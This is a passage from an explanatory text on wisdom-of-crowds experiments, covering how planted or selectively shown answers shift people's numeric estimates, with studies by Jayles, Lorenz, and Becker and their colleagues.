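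People also compromised more when it helped them. When 43% of the participants were planted, compromises rose from 50% of answers with the lowest planted answers to 68% with the highest, and the share of people who kept their own estimate fell from 38% to 25%. This was partly because high planted answers were further from most people's own estimates, and people in these experiments gave more weight to distant answers. Jayles and colleagues suggest that people may also find it easier to dismiss a number that is too small than one that is too large, because they have little experience with very large quantities.

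This protection works only against answers that are too high. According to their model, planted answers below about 28% of the truth would make the crowd's median less accurate. Answers that are too high would do so only if they were about 2,000 times the truth, even when they made up 43% of the sequence. I would not trust the second figure, because it is far outside the range they tested, and people will presumably stop compromising when they see an impossible answer, such as a city population of ten billion.

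The Zurich experiment accidentally included a similar push. The ordinary mean that Lorenz and colleagues showed students was far above most of their answers and usually well above the truth, as with the 838 murders. Students who moved part of the way toward it raised the crowd's central answer, which had been too low. According to Lorenz and colleagues, this is why the crowd's error fell slightly. Madirolas and de Polavieja found no clear shift in the central answer when students saw all the individual answers instead.

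### Choosing which real answers to show

Planting false numbers requires already knowing the truth, which leaves little need for a crowd. In the 2021 experiment with 216 students, Jayles and colleagues used neither the truth nor invented answers. Earlier data had shown that the logarithm of a crowd's median is usually about 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth, so if the truth is a million, the median tends to be about 250,000. The researchers therefore divided the logarithm of a group's median by 0.9 to get a rough estimate of the truth, and showed each student the real answers from other group members that were closest to this estimate.

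The researchers showed students randomly chosen answers, the answers closest to the group's median, or answers near the corrected value. The crowd's accuracy improved most when students saw answers near the corrected value. Students also gave more weight to answers higher than their own than to lower ones, which helped counter the underestimation.

The students knew they would receive other participants' answers, but not how the researchers had selected those answers. A website that decides whose opinions its users see could use the same method to make those users less accurate.

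The method also works only when the direction of the bias is known, and for some questions it isn't. Becker and colleagues asked some groups what percentage of the people in a photograph were wearing hats, and others what percentage were not. Anyone who guesses too low on one version should guess too high by the same amount on the other, so a rule that always shows people higher answers would improve one crowd's estimates and worsen the other's.
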